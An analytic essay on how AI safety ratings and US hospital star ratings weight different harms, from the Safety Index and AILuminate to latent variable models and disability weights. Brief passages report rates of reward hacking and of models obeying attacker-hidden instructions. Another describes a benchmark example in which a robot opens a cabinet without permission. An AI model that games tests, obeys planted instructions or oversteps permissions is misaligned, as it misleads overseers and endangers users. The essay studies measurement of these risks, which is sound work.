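The institute does not say how much the weights would have to change to reverse this order, but its published grades allow a rough estimate. The estimate is a range because the institute gives only letter grades for the domains, and each letter covers several possible scores (a C- runs from 1.7 to just under 2.0). If the other five domains keep equal weights, Z.ai passes Meta once Current Harms reaches a threshold somewhere between 38 and 49 per cent of the total weight. Meta would still lead if that domain's weight doubled. But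 a parent who cares mainly about what the products do to people might reasonably give Current Harms more than half the weight, and would then rank Z.ai higher.

Z.ai's lead over Alibaba Cloud is much less secure, at 0.88 to 0.87. Alibaba Cloud has a D- for governance and Z.ai has an F, so a little extra weight on governance could reverse their order.

### Leaving the weights to reviewers

The Future of Life Institute sets no weights for the indicators within each domain. Seven experts in AI and its governance read sheets of evidence and gave each company a letter grade for each domain in their field. They could emphasise whichever indicators they thought most critical. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades for each domain and kept the individual grades confidential, so an outsider cannot work out how much weight watermarking received relative to user privacy, or whether any two reviewers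 agreed on that weighting.

There is a good case for this freedom, partly because the evidence includes benchmark percentages, lawsuits and policy documents, which are hard to put on one scale. Reviewers can also respond to combinations of facts that a weighted sum would handle badly. In Current Harms, documented injuries lowered the grades of companies with strong benchmark results. If the nine indicators had carried equal fixed weights, even the worst possible incident record could have lowered a company's score by only a ninth of the domain's points.

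The institute acknowledges an "inherent tension" between letting experts weight indicators and keeping the grades consistent across reviewers and domains. Military use of AI, a new indicator this summer, is a likely example. The institute reports that reviewers explicitly weighed it only for Anthropic, yet OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also reversed earlier bans on military use, and xAI and Mistral were seeking defence partnerships. The reviewers may have singled out Anthropic because news reports had linked its technology to a strike on a school. Without the reviewers' weights, readers can't tell whether they judged Anthropic's case to be worse or overlooked the others.

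Reviewers also treated missing evidence in different ways. When grading governance at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, some found little to evaluate, while others noted that nobody had reported retaliation against a whistleblower. All three companies still received an F.

Reviewers' discretion also makes changes over time harder to interpret. OpenAI's overall grade fell from C+ in the previous edition to C, because its score of 2.28 was just below the 2.3 boundary between the two grades, though one passage of the index still gives the grade as C+. Between editions, the panel gained a member and Current Harms gained two indicators. Nobody outside the institute can tell how much of the fall, if any, came from a change in how reviewers weighted the evidence.

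### Weights fixed in advance

Stelling and colleagues, by contrast, scored each company on 65 criteria and weighted each criterion by how important they judged it to be for managing risk. The criteria are grouped into four equally weighted dimensions. They published the weights, so critics can examine them, but the method is still open to Munda and Nardo's objection to importance weights.

The scoring scale also contains trade-offs. A framework gets 0 per cent on a criterion it never mentions, 10 for a bare mention, 25 for partial treatment and 50 for moderate treatment. The remaining steps are 75, 90 and 100. Going from partial to moderate treatment therefore earns two and a half times as many points as going from no mention to a bare mention. The authors wanted finer steps at the extremes because distinguishing absence from minimal presence takes more precision than distinguishing the middle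 grades. That is a reason to have more steps there, but it doesn't show how many points each step should be worth.

Because the dimension scores are public, anyone can test how much the ranking depends on the equal weights.

| Score in per cent | Risk identification | Risk analysis and evaluation | Risk treatment | Risk governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26 | 21 | 41 | 49 | 34 |
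| OpenAI | 32 | 28 | 38 | 35 | 33 |
| Meta | 23 | 27 | 20 | 15 | 21 |
| Google DeepMind | 22 | 21 | 27 | 11 | 20 |

Meta narrowly beats Google DeepMind, which does better only on risk treatment, the measures a company commits to for keeping risk down. Suppose risk treatment has weight t and the other three dimensions share the rest equally. The two scores are then

Meta: 20t + 21.7(1 − t)

Google DeepMind: 27t + 18(1 − t)

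They are equal when t is about 0.34, so Google DeepMind moves ahead if the weight on risk treatment rises from 25 per cent to just over 34. A smaller change alters first place. Anthropic leads because of its governance score, and the same calculation puts OpenAI first if the weight on governance falls from 25 per cent to about 19. Stelling and colleagues do not give these switching points, which are approximate because the published scores are rounded. It is hard to imagine evidence that could show governance should count for 25 per cent of the total rather than 19.

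Other comparisons in the table do not depend on the dimension weights. OpenAI scores higher than Meta and Google DeepMind on all four dimensions, and it beats nine of the other 11 companies in the same way. Only different scores, or different weights for the criteria within a dimension, could change these results.

Equal weights also do not give the dimensions equal influence here. Governance scores range from 7 to 49 per cent across the 12 companies, while scores for risk analysis and evaluation range only from 5 to 28 per cent, so governance can create larger differences between companies' overall scores.

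The Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's four dimensions as the indicators for its Safety Frameworks domain, but leaves the grading to its reviewers. They gave Google DeepMind a C and Meta a C-, whereas SaferAI ranked Meta above Google DeepMind. Different weights may not be the reason, because both companies updated their frameworks between the two assessments. SaferAI has since updated its ratings too. Stelling and colleagues attribute an earlier disagreement with the institute to a difference in scope. They count only written commitments, and they found that Google DeepMind relied more on phrases that leave its options open.

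PatientAgentBench also uses fixed weights, but they are unequal. Vatanparvar and colleagues at Amazon chose them after discussion with clinicians on their team, and describe them as "value judgments about relative importance". Each conversation gets a score from 1 to 5 on six dimensions. Clinical safety has the largest weight, 2.0, and workflow accuracy comes next with 1.6. Triage quality and clinical helpfulness have 1.4 each, task completion has 1.0, and conversational quality has the smallest weight, 0.9. One point of clinical safety therefore counts as much as about 2.2 points of conversational quality.

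The researchers checked the scores more thoroughly than the weights. Two AI models judged every conversation, and eight licensed clinicians independently scored a sample of 75. The models' score came within one point of the clinicians' average in 79 to 93 per cent of conversations, depending on the dimension. No similar test exists for the weights. A study could test whether other clinicians would choose the same weights, but agreement among clinicians would not settle whether patients should accept them.

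Replacing the clinicians' weights with equal ones leaves all ten tested models in the same order. GPT-5.5 would overtake the leader, Claude Opus 4.8, only if conversational quality were weighted slightly more heavily than clinical safety is now.

The extra weight on safety also does less than it might seem to. Suppose an agent fails to give crisis resources to a suicidal patient, which requires a safety score of 1, but gets 5 on everything else. Equal weights would give that conversation 4.33 out of 5. The clinicians' weights give it 4.04, which is still higher than the average score of six of the ten models. Vatanparvar and colleagues warn that their overall score is "not a safety gate" and that users should look at each dimension separately. (Some ratings of children's AI products have red lines for this purpose.)

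### Weights set by the number of test questions

AILuminate has no explicit weights. In version 1.0, which Ghosh and colleagues describe, every hazard has the same number of prompts, so the overall violation rate equals an equally weighted average of the 12 hazards' rates.

Every violation therefore counts the same, whatever the hazard. A response that helps someone make a nerve agent counts as much as legal advice without a disclaimer. An "Excellent" grade allows up to 12 violations among the 12,000 responses. A chatbot that helped with chemical weapons 12 times and made no other mistakes could still be "Excellent" overall, while one that gave unqualified financial advice 13 times would miss the top grade.

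The separate weapons grade would show the first chatbot's problem, since 12 violations in 1,000 prompts is a rate of 1.2 per cent. The hazard grades use different exchange rates from the overall grade because each compares the chatbot's failure rate with the reference system's rate for that hazard. Suppose the reference system fails on 4 per cent of prompts seeking specialised advice and 0.5 per cent of prompts about weapons. One extra weapons failure then changes the chatbot's weapons ratio eight times as much as one extra advice failure changes its advice ratio. A buyer who averaged the 12 hazard grades would be applying these exchange rates, probably without knowing it.

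MLCommons bought most of the prompts from three suppliers and chose to require an equal number for each hazard. If it had ordered 2,000 prompts about privacy and 1,000 about each of the other hazards, privacy would have counted twice as much as any other. It could also have copied the mix of requests that chatbots receive in ordinary use. Weapons would then have had almost no effect on the grade, because requests for help with nerve agents are presumably very rare.

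Anyone applying the standard can also drop sexual content or specialised advice where those are harmless, which raises each remaining hazard's share of the score. All violations now count equally, but that may change, because Ghosh and colleagues list a graded severity scale as a possible improvement. Someone would then have to decide how many mild violations equal a grave one.

PatientAgentBench also has hidden weights of this sort. Its designers made about two thirds of the 1,200 scenarios medically complicated, far more than they would expect in a natural mix of patients, so an agent's mistakes with complicated cases count for more than they would in an ordinary clinic. When a routine conversation gives an agent little chance to show its skill on a dimension, the score for that dimension defaults to 4. The more often this happens, the less that dimension separates models, whatever its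 official weight.

Some raters report each hazard separately. In December 2026, the AI safety start-up Gray Swan launched a tracker that covers 17 benchmarks. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, different models did best on different tests. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate of reward hacking (exploiting loopholes to score well without doing the task), at 0.8 per cent. Google's Gemini 4 Argon was best at resisting instructions that attackers hide in the material a model reads. These attacks succeeded against it 2.3 per cent of the time.

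### Are equal weights neutral?

EmbodiedGovBench has 22 adjustable weights. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that they have not calibrated any of them empirically. They defend equal weighting as a "neutral default" that favours no dimension in advance. Equal weighting seems fair if nobody has a reason to count one harm more than another.

But Qin and colleagues' own benchmark shows the difficulty of choosing weights. They measure seven dimensions with 18 metrics and group the dimensions into four families. They weight the families equally, and also the metrics within each family. They could just as well have given equal weight to all 18 metrics, or to the seven dimensions.

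| Share of the overall score, in per cent | Equal families (the default) | Equal metrics | Equal dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised use of capabilities | 25 | 17 | 14 |
| Safety of upgrades | 20 | 22 | 14 |
| Recovery from failures | 19 | 17 | 14 |
| Completeness of audit records | 17 | 22 | 14 |
| Response to human override | 8 | 11 | 14 |
| Control as conditions worsen | 6 | 6 | 14 |
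| Policies that still work in new settings | 5 | 6 | 14 |

Under the default weights, unauthorised use counts five times as much as whether policies still work in new settings. That may be a sensible priority, but it results from how the authors grouped the metrics, and they do not argue for it.

In their worked example, a kitchen robot looking for a mug opens a cabinet without the permission it needs. Under the default weights, this breach lowers the robot's score by about 0.10 points out of a possible 1. Its incomplete audit record, which scores 0.6 out of 1, lowers the score by less than 0.02. The breach therefore counts as about six times as bad as the gap in the record. That ratio needs a defence like any other, even if someone might agree with it.

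The Safety Index has the same problem. Its Governance and Accountability domain has four indicators, three of them about whistleblowing. If a reviewer weighted the indicators within each domain equally, whistleblowing would make up 12.5 per cent of the overall score, while a company's record of major safety incidents would make up 1.9 per cent. Reviewers can correct for this within a domain, but they can't move weight between domains.

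Equal weighting also means nothing without a common scale, as the rescaling of Systems A, B and C showed. In the Safety Index, raising a grade from F to C in Information Sharing earns as many points as doing so in Existential Safety, which covers preparation for AI that could match or exceed human abilities. The reviewers graded against absolute standards, so somebody had to decide how good a plan for such AI must be to earn a C. A stricter standard would have had much the same effect as changing the domain's weight.

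Equal weights are easier to defend as practical than as neutral. They are simple enough that a reader can check an average of six domain scores in a minute. They are also unlikely to be mistaken for a scientific finding, whereas a weight of 17.3 per cent would suggest a precision that no rater has.

Equal weights are also easier to keep fixed, because a rater who starts with unequal ones will face requests to adjust them. Any fixed weights, equal or not, stay the same when a new company joins the ranking or the rater's priorities shift, so a change in the score is more likely to reflect a change in the companies. The Safety Index added two indicators to Current Harms this summer, and the domain still counts for a sixth of the total.

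Equal weights are also harder to manipulate. A rater who could set the four SaferAI weights freely could put Google DeepMind above Meta by shifting only about nine percentage points of weight. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI helped the technology company G42 write its safety framework, which ranked third. Because the four dimensions count equally, readers have less reason to suspect that anyone chose the top-level weights to suit G42. The authors still chose the criteria and the weights within each dimension, however.

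This protection is incomplete, because a rater can get much the same result by redrawing the categories. It also does little to stop companies from chasing easy points. The Future of Life Institute says its recommendations can help companies raise their future scores "with relatively modest effort", and its suggestions for Z.ai include publishing a whistleblower policy. That would be a real improvement, but a company interested only in its grade would start with whatever takes the least effort per point, regardless of how much harm that prevents. Confidential weights, like those of the institute's reviewers, make it harder for companies to identify the easiest points, but they also make bias among the reviewers harder to detect.

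Qin and colleagues recommend that raters recalculate their rankings under at least three sets of weights and report every pair that changes places, which is more useful than claiming neutrality. Anthropic's first place in the Safety Index would hold up well under this test. OpenAI scores higher only on Risk Assessment, though both companies have a C+ there, so OpenAI would rank first only if that domain had more than half of the total weight.

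## Deriving weights from statistical patterns in the data

Some raters avoid choosing weights, even equal ones, by calculating them from the scores. They start with a table with a row for each hospital or AI system and a column for each measure. They then use a statistical program to find patterns in the table, usually measures that rise and fall together, and turn them into weights.

### Principal components

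Principal components analysis first puts every measure on a scale with the same average and spread. It then finds the weighted sum on which the rated systems differ most, among all sums whose squared weights add up to 1. The analysis also gives the share of the table's total variation that this sum, called the first principal component, captures. Measures that move together tend to get large weights, because adding them spreads the systems further apart.

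Across systems A, B and C, self-harm and weapons failures are perfectly correlated, and privacy leaks have a correlation of −0.99 with both. The resulting weights are about 0.58 for self-harm, 0.58 for weapons and −0.58 for privacy. A lower total means less harm, so the negative privacy weight lets a system improve its score by leaking more data.

Three systems are too few for a serious analysis, but a larger sample would not necessarily help. If developers do reduce some harms in ways that weaken privacy, a hundred systems could show the same pattern. The usual check would not catch the problem either, because this component captures 99 per cent of the variation. A rater would have to notice the minus sign and decide that it was unacceptable.

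### One hidden factor

A latent variable model adds a theory about why measures move together. Adelman (2020), in *An Efficient Frontier Approach to Scoring and Ranking Hospital Performance*, analyses the model that the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), a US government agency, used in its hospital star ratings. For each measure *i*, the model assumes that

yᵢ = νᵢ + δᵢf + εᵢ

Here yᵢ is a hospital's result on measure i, νᵢ is the average result on that measure, and f is the hospital's hidden level of quality. The same f appears in the equation for every measure in the group. εᵢ is random noise that is unrelated across measures.

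The remaining term, δᵢ, is the measure's loading. When the measures are standardized, the loading is the correlation between the measure and hidden quality. A measure with a loading of 0.9 follows hidden quality closely, and one with a loading of 0 is uncorrelated with it.

Nobody can observe f, so the program infers the loadings from the correlations between measures. If a single factor accounts for all of these correlations, the correlation between two measures should equal the product of their loadings. The program finds the loadings that best fit the correlations in the data, then uses them to estimate each hospital's f, which is the hospital's score.

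In the simplest case, where every hospital reports every measure for an average number of patients, a measure's weight in the estimate is proportional to

δᵢ / (1 − δᵢ²)

This formula exaggerates differences between loadings. A measure with a loading of 0.9 gets about 23 times the weight of a measure with a loading of 0.2.

### The US hospital star ratings

CMS began publishing the ratings in July 2016, giving most American hospitals one to five stars. The ratings later used 57 measures in seven groups. People chose the group weights, which were 22 per cent each for mortality, safety, readmission and patient experience, and 4 per cent each for effectiveness, timeliness and the use of medical imaging.

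Stakeholders could accept those weights, but it was unclear how to weight the individual measures within a group. CMS therefore ran a separate latent variable model for each group. According to Chicago Booth's *A Problem with Hospital Ratings—and How to Fix It*, this meant that CMS didn't have to set the weights by hand, which could have introduced bias, and could easily add new measures.

The safety group had eight measures. Six covered infections, and one covered complications after planned hip and knee replacements. The eighth, PSI-90, combined ten kinds of complication, including falls, pressure ulcers and sepsis after surgery. In the early releases, PSI-90 received nearly all of the group's weight. In the data for the July 2018 release, the weight moved to hip and knee complications, which affect far fewer patients.

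Rush University Medical Center in Chicago learned from a preview that it would fall from five stars to three, although it had improved on many measures. According to McKnight's, Rush found that a single measure had made up about 98 per cent of a hospital's safety score in every release.

Relias Media's *Medical Center Says CMS Star Ratings Miscalculated* reports that a CMS spokesperson called Rush's analysis "inaccurate" and said nobody had demonstrated a miscalculation. The claim about miscalculation could be true in a narrow sense, because a program can follow its formula correctly and still produce weights that nobody would defend. CMS nevertheless withheld the July ratings from the public.

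The agency later asked for comments on its method in *Overall Hospital Quality Star Rating on Hospital Compare Public Input Request* (2019), written by YNHHSC/CORE, the Yale research centre that develops the ratings. The centre attributes the shifts partly to changes in PSI-90, which had new data, new diagnostic codes and new weights for its ten components. It calculated that 152 of 3,630 hospitals would have moved by at least two stars between December 2017 and July 2018, compared with 69 of 3,600 in the previous period.

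CMS published new ratings in February 2019 after adjusting the model. PSI-90 dominated the safety group again, and Rush received four stars.

### The knife edge

Adelman argues that the model was unstable because the measures in most groups did not share a single cause. The first principal component of a group typically explained only 20 to 40 per cent of the variance, while analysts generally look for at least 70 to 90 per cent. Fitting a single factor to such data can produce "knife-edge" instability, in which a tiny change in correlations moves all the weight from some measures to others.

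An adapted version of Adelman's example has four measures. Falls and pressure ulcers have a correlation of 0.49, two kinds of infection have a correlation of 0.51, and neither pair is correlated with the other.

1. The data need two hidden factors, one for each pair, but the model allows only one.
2. The program keeps the factor that fits the data best. The infections have the slightly higher correlation, so they get all the weight, and falls and pressure ulcers get none.
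3. The next year's national data put the correlation at 0.51 for falls and pressure ulcers and 0.49 for the infections. All the weight moves to falls and pressure ulcers.
4. Meanwhile, one hospital improves from 1.0 to 1.2 on both infections and from 0 to 0.4 on falls and pressure ulcers. If its score is the average of the measures that count, it drops from 1.0 to 0.4.

The hospital improved on everything and did nothing to cause the change in national correlations.

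All the weight can also go to one measure when all the measures are related. Suppose the first of three measures has a correlation of 0.5 with each of the others. Since no loading can exceed 1, a single factor could produce those correlations only if the other two measures had loadings of at least 0.5, which would make their correlation with each other at least 0.25. If that correlation is lower, the program's best fit treats the first measure as the hidden factor itself and gives the other two no weight.

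Something similar probably happened in the real ratings. In December 2017, hospital-wide readmissions received nearly all the weight in the readmission group, as PSI-90 did in the safety group. Adelman thinks this concentration likely results from allowing only one factor where there are several.

This made it hard for hospitals to know which improvements would count. In an interview with Chicago Booth, Adelman compared the system to a teacher who announces only at the end of term how much each test and paper was worth, and bases those weights on how the students did.

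### Choices that remained

CMS still had to make decisions that affected the weights when it used a latent variable model. A complication rate based on 2,000 patients is more reliable than one based on 20, so the model gave more influence to results with larger denominators (usually the number of patients). YNHHSC/CORE tested other ways of accounting for reliability on the February 2019 data and got very different results.

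| Loading in the safety group, February 2019 | Denominator (method in use) | Logarithm of denominator | Width of confidence interval | No adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSI-90 | 0.90 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| Hip and knee complications | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| Bloodstream infections from central lines | 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.62 |
| Urinary infections from catheters | 0.01 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
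| *C. difficile* infections | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.09 |

There are technical arguments for each approach, and most of the outside experts CMS consulted favoured confidence intervals. But the choice also determined whether bloodstream infections counted for almost nothing or for more than any other measure, and none of the technical arguments concerned how bad those infections are.

CMS made one such choice in its February 2019 adjustments, when it replaced the number of predicted infections in the infection measures with the number of procedures, patient days or days with a device in place. YNHHSC/CORE's July 2018 loadings appear to use the new counts, and PSI-90 has the highest loading, at 0.88. If so, this change was enough to shift the weight from hip and knee complications back to PSI-90.

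The other adjustment concerned negative loadings. In the July 2018 data, infections after hysterectomy had a slightly negative loading, so in theory a hospital could lose points for preventing them. The effect was negligible, but CMS decided to drop any measure with a statistically significant negative loading. Dropping a measure gives it a weight of zero, even though the infections harm patients just as much whether or not they correlate with other complications.

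### Correlation and severity

Principal components and latent variable models base weights on which failures tend to occur together, and neither uses any information about how bad a harm is. If researchers discovered that the average privacy leak does ten times as much damage as anyone had thought, the number of leaks in the tester's table and all the correlations would stay the same, so the weights would not change.

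A harm that is unrelated to the others will get little weight even if it is very serious. The measure for *C. difficile*, a dangerous gut infection, had a loading of 0.01 in the December 2017 ratings. Adelman found small hospitals that reported no other safety measure and did badly on this one, yet received a safety score close to the national average. In a score for chatbots, help with weapons could also get little weight if what prevents it has little to do with what prevents everyday mistakes.

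Analysts disagree on how correlation between measures should affect their weights: those who worry about double counting give correlated measures less weight, whereas a latent variable model gives them more. *Predicting Hospital Overall Quality Star Ratings in the USA* (2021) criticises the hospital ratings for double counting and finds that 20 of the 57 measures are enough to predict a hospital's stars. But this approach derives its weights from the stars that CMS had already awarded, so they reflect the agency's judgements. Oddly, it also found that hospitals with more responsive staff were less likely to get five stars, other things being equal.

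Defenders of latent variable models can reply that the model was meant to estimate one trait, the quality of care, from several imperfect signs of it, and not to compare harms. A school might estimate mathematical ability from several tests in the same way. Correlation is good evidence for that purpose, because a test that disagrees with all the others is probably unreliable or measuring something else, and should count for less.

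This is a good reply when one trait plausibly drives all the measures and the data support that. The patient experience group came closest to meeting these conditions. Its 11 measures came from the same survey of the same patients, and it was the only group in which the first component explained more than 70 per cent of the variance. The model also spread the weight across all 11 measures.

The mortality group is a harder case. YNHHSC/CORE divides the variation captured by the strongest factor by the variation captured by the second-strongest, and looks for a ratio above 3. The ratio was 9.55 for mortality and 2.34 for safety. The mortality loadings also changed by no more than 0.05 between releases. But judging by the published figures, the strongest factor accounted for only about 31 per cent of the total variation in the seven death rates, so most of the differences between hospitals had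 other causes.

Even a well-fitting model is suitable only if the rater wants to measure the hidden factor itself. The hospital model gave more weight to deaths after heart failure than to deaths after pneumonia because heart failure deaths correlated more strongly with that factor. This weighting may be sensible for estimating a hospital's general quality, but it is hard to defend as a measure of harm, because pneumonia affects more people and a death from it is no less bad.

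An AI safety rater could reasonably use a latent variable model to combine five sets of prompts that all test for dangerous replies about self-harm. This would help the rater identify the least reliable set, but not compare self-harm with privacy.

### The change to simple averages

In September 2020, an expert panel convened by the National Quality Forum, a healthcare standards body, supported replacing the latent variable model with simple averages (NQF, 2020). CMS (2020) confirmed the change that December, and it took effect with the 2021 ratings. AAMC's *Overall Hospital Quality Star Rating Methodology for Public Release in CY 2021* (2021), a presentation by an association of medical schools and teaching hospitals, reports that CMS dropped the model because people found it hard to understand and hospitals could not predict the loadings.

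Each measure now has the same weight as the others in its group. CMS also merged the three smallest groups into one, called timely and effective care, with their combined weight of 12 per cent. Mortality, safety, readmission and patient experience kept 22 per cent each. These weights were still in use in 2026, when a presentation in the Hospital IQR Program's *Overall Hospital Quality Star Ratings* (2026) described the overall score as a "policy-based" weighted average. (That year CMS also introduced a cap on the ratings of hospitals with poor safety results.)

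The description is accurate, and it also applies to the equal weights within groups. For a hospital that reported all eight safety measures, PSI-90's share of the overall score fell from nearly 22 per cent to 2.75 per cent. Infections after hysterectomy now count as much as PSI-90, which covers ten kinds of complication. YNHHSC/CORE had earlier considered replacing PSI-90 with its ten components. Under simple averaging, the components would together make up 59 per cent of the safety group, compared with 12.5 per cent for PSI-90.

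YNHHSC/CORE had worried that people would struggle to agree on explicit weights, which it called "arbitrary". Simple averages avoided that disagreement but did not show that the measures matter equally. AAMC calculated that 37 per cent of its member hospitals would gain at least one star compared with the January 2020 ratings and 10 per cent would lose at least one. The switch to simple averages was not the only cause of those shifts, since other changes to the method and newer data also contributed.

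The weights still vary between hospitals, because many hospitals do not report every measure. If a hospital reports nothing on safety or patient experience, CMS spreads their combined 44 per cent across the other groups, so mortality and readmission count for 39 per cent each. The American Hospital Association's brief *Understanding CMS' Changes to Hospital Overall Star Ratings* (2022) found that about a quarter of hospitals lacked a score in at least one group. It also found that the new method was fairly stable overall. The method gave 60 per cent of hospitals the same rating on 2020 and 2021 data, and moved another 36 per cent by one star.

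### Giving each hospital its most flattering weights

Data envelopment analysis gives each hospital or system its own weights, without relying on correlation. It chooses the weights that bring the unit's overall score as close as possible to the best score any unit gets with those same weights. The inputs are the scores and any limits on the weights. The outputs are a set of weights for each unit and an efficiency score, which is 1 if no other unit scores higher with those weights.

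System A scores 1 if all the weight is on privacy, where it has the best record. System B scores 1 if all the weight is on self-harm or on weapons. No weights give System C a 1, because an even mix of A and B would have 150 dangerous self-harm replies, 300 privacy leaks and 30 weapons failures, which is better than C's 160, 320 and 32. In the version of the method that Adelman builds on, C's efficiency is about 0.87. The analysis shows that no weighted sum of the three harms would rank C first, but it leaves A and B tied.

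Adelman proves that a hospital with the best result on a single measure can count as fully efficient even if it is the worst on every other measure. Adelman's alternative to the CMS model therefore restricts the weights:

- Each group keeps the total weight that CMS gave it.
- If one measure in a group affects three times as many patients nationally as another, it must have at least three times the weight.
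- Every measure that a hospital reports must have some weight.

Within these limits, the program finds the weights that bring a hospital closest to the best performers. If several sets of weights tie, it picks the one that gives the hospital the highest score.

With this method, small changes in the data no longer cause large changes in the scores. A hospital that does at least as well as before on every measure cannot lose points, provided the best national results and the limits on its weights stay the same. When Adelman divided 3,692 hospitals into five equal groups by score, 71 per cent were in the same group under both methods. Nearly half of the smallest rural hospitals changed groups, largely because they did not report the measures to which the CMS model had given most of its weight.

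The restrictions contain value judgements. CMS chose the group weights, and setting the remaining weights to favour each hospital means the same infection can count for less at a hospital with a poor record on infections. Adelman describes this as giving hospitals the benefit of the doubt, but a rater who cared more about warning patients might prefer the least favourable weights.

The rule about patient numbers assumes that all the measures in a group are equally serious for each patient affected. In the effectiveness group, the rule gave an average of 3.7 of the 4 available percentage points to the measure of patients who left the emergency department without being seen. In the safety group, it gave an average of 6.6 percentage points to hip and knee complications and 0.05 to bloodstream infections with MRSA, a drug-resistant bacterium.

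Even the number of patients affected depends on what the rater counts. The MRSA measure covers everyone in a hospital, but CMS was still using predicted infections, which are rare, as the denominator. Counting all the patients at risk would presumably have given MRSA far more weight than hip and knee complications.

Adelman acknowledges the assumption of equal seriousness and says it would be "trivial" to add an adjustment factor for each measure. The arithmetic would be easy, but choosing the factors would mean deciding how many people leaving an emergency department untreated are as bad as one MRSA infection, which cannot be determined from hospital performance data.

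## Converting harms into a common unit

MRSA infections and patients leaving an emergency department untreated would be easier to compare if both harms were measured in the same unit. Researchers could estimate how much healthy life is lost to each harm, or how much money each costs, and divide one harm's figure by the other's to get an exchange rate. A rater with such figures for every harm would not need to choose any weights.

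### Years of healthy life

One disability-adjusted life year (DALY) is one lost year of healthy life. The formula adds two kinds of loss:

DALYs = years of life lost to early death + years lived with disability

"Disability" here covers any loss of health, even a brief one. To find the years lived with disability, researchers multiply the number of people with a condition by how long it lasts and by a disability weight, which runs from 0 for full health to 1 for a state equivalent to death. *New disability weights for the global burden of disease* (Salomon, 2010) explains that these weights allow death and illness to be measured in the same unit.

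The table below applies the formula to invented data for one year of injuries linked to a chatbot, but the disability weights come from *Disability weights for the Global Burden of Disease 2013 study* (Salomon, Haagsma and colleagues, 2015).

| Invented injuries | Disability weight | Calculation | DALYs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 death, 50 years early | – | 1 × 50 | 50 |
| 100 moderate episodes of depression, six months each | 0.396 | 100 × 0.5 × 0.396 | 19.8 |
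| 1,000 cases of mild anxiety, one year each | 0.030 | 1,000 × 1 × 0.030 | 30 |
| 200 poisonings, one week each | 0.163 | 200 × 1/52 × 0.163 | 0.6 |

The total is about 100 DALYs, and the single death accounts for half of it. One such death counts as much as about 250 of the depression episodes.

The same method could supply weights for Systems A, B and C if researchers knew what injuries each kind of failure caused. Suppose one dangerous self-harm reply in 1,000 leads to a death that takes away 50 years of life, and one privacy leak in 100 gives somebody mild anxiety for a month. The average reply then causes 0.05 DALYs and the average leak 0.000025, so one reply does as much harm as 2,000 leaks. System B has 100 fewer such replies than System A and 400 more leaks, so it would be much safer than System A, even before counting its better record on weapons.

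How often a failure leads to an injury is a factual question, though a hard one. The disability weights are more difficult to classify.

### From survey answers to disability weights

The Global Burden of Disease (GBD) study estimates how much health people lose to each disease and injury worldwide. According to *Reflections on key methodological decisions in national burden of disease assessments*, the study's first large set of weights came from ten health experts, who evaluated 483 health states. Critics objected to relying on so few people, all of them professionals.

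Salomon, Vos and colleagues (2012), in *Common values in assessing health outcomes from disease and injury*, replaced those weights with new ones based on surveys of the public. They interviewed 13,902 people in Bangladesh, Indonesia, Peru, Tanzania and the United States, and 16,328 people from 167 countries took part online. The surveys covered 220 health states. Each question briefly described two people and asked which was healthier. For example, one might have constant, overwhelming sadness and be unable to function, while the other drinks heavily and has trouble with daily tasks when drunk.

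Nobody had to put a number on anything. The researchers got numbers from nearly 380,000 of these comparisons in four steps:

1. They assumed that each health state has a score, and that the share of people who call one state healthier depends on the gap between the two scores. If the scores are equal, people split 50–50. With a gap of one unit, 84 per cent choose the same state, and with a gap of two units, 98 per cent do.
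2. A statistical program found the scores that best fitted all the answers.
3. These scores show how far apart health states are but not how any of them compares with death. For 30 states, some of the online participants therefore answered a different question, which compared the benefits of programmes that save lives with those of programmes that prevent illness.
4. The researchers used these answers to convert every score to a weight *w* between 0 and 1. They did this by fitting a straight line between the scores and ln(*w* / (1 − *w*)), a transformation known as the logit.

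The surveys agreed closely. Scores from each country correlated at 0.9 or higher with the combined results, except in Bangladesh, where the correlation was 0.75. These figures are somewhat inflated because the combined results included each country's own answers. The online and Tanzanian scores correlated at 0.89, although 93 per cent of the online participants had higher education and only 1 per cent of the Tanzanians did.

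For the 2015 update, Salomon and colleagues added 30,660 people from Hungary, Italy, the Netherlands and Sweden and increased the number of health states to 235. Individual answers were unreliable. Only 71 per cent of people who saw the same pair twice gave the same answer both times, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. But random errors largely cancel out over so many answers, and most weights barely changed.

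This is good evidence that people in very different places put health states in a similar order, but weaker evidence that they share exchange rates, because two countries' weights can correlate perfectly even if every weight in one country is twice as high. *How do Japanese rate the severity of different diseases and injuries?* used the same kind of survey with 37,318 people in Japan. The Japanese weights correlated highly with the GBD weights but differed from them by more than a factor of two for 55 of 226 health states.

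### The comparison with death

The evidence that countries agree also does not cover trade-offs between illness and death. Salomon and colleagues (2012) left the question about life-saving programmes out of the household surveys, so they could not say whether people in different countries make similar trade-offs. The European survey included the question, but *Assessing disability weights based on the responses of 30,660 people* (Haagsma, Maertens de Noordhout and colleagues, 2015) found the answers unusable for this purpose because many people seemed to be answering at random.

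The 2015 weights therefore still depend on the earlier online answers, which came from about 4,000 people, according to *Disability Weights*, a forum post about the method. These people chose to take part, and most online participants were highly educated.

A different answer to this question would change the relative weights of health states as well as the value of a death. Suppose it raised every health state's weight by one unit on the logit scale. A mild condition's weight would rise from 0.04 to 0.10, and a severe one's from 0.70 to 0.86. A year with the severe condition would then count as much as 8.5 years with the mild one instead of 17.5, even though people's judgments about which was healthier had not changed.

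### What "healthier" means

Erik Nord, who studies the valuation of health, doubted that "health" has a clear enough meaning to support a single scale. The blog post *Assesment and review* (2013) quotes his argument that, in everyday language, people with a disability are not necessarily ill and neither are the dead, so asking who is healthier may distort the weights for both disability and death. Nord also objected that the researchers had turned simple rankings into numerical weights without validating the result, and that they had overstated international agreement.

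The weight for blindness fell from 0.600 in the 1990s to 0.195 in the 2010 GBD study. *The Lancet Global Health Commission on Global Eye Health* notes that the apparent global importance of cataracts fell substantially as a result. Possible reasons for the lower weight include a change in what the weights measured, new descriptions, and new respondents.

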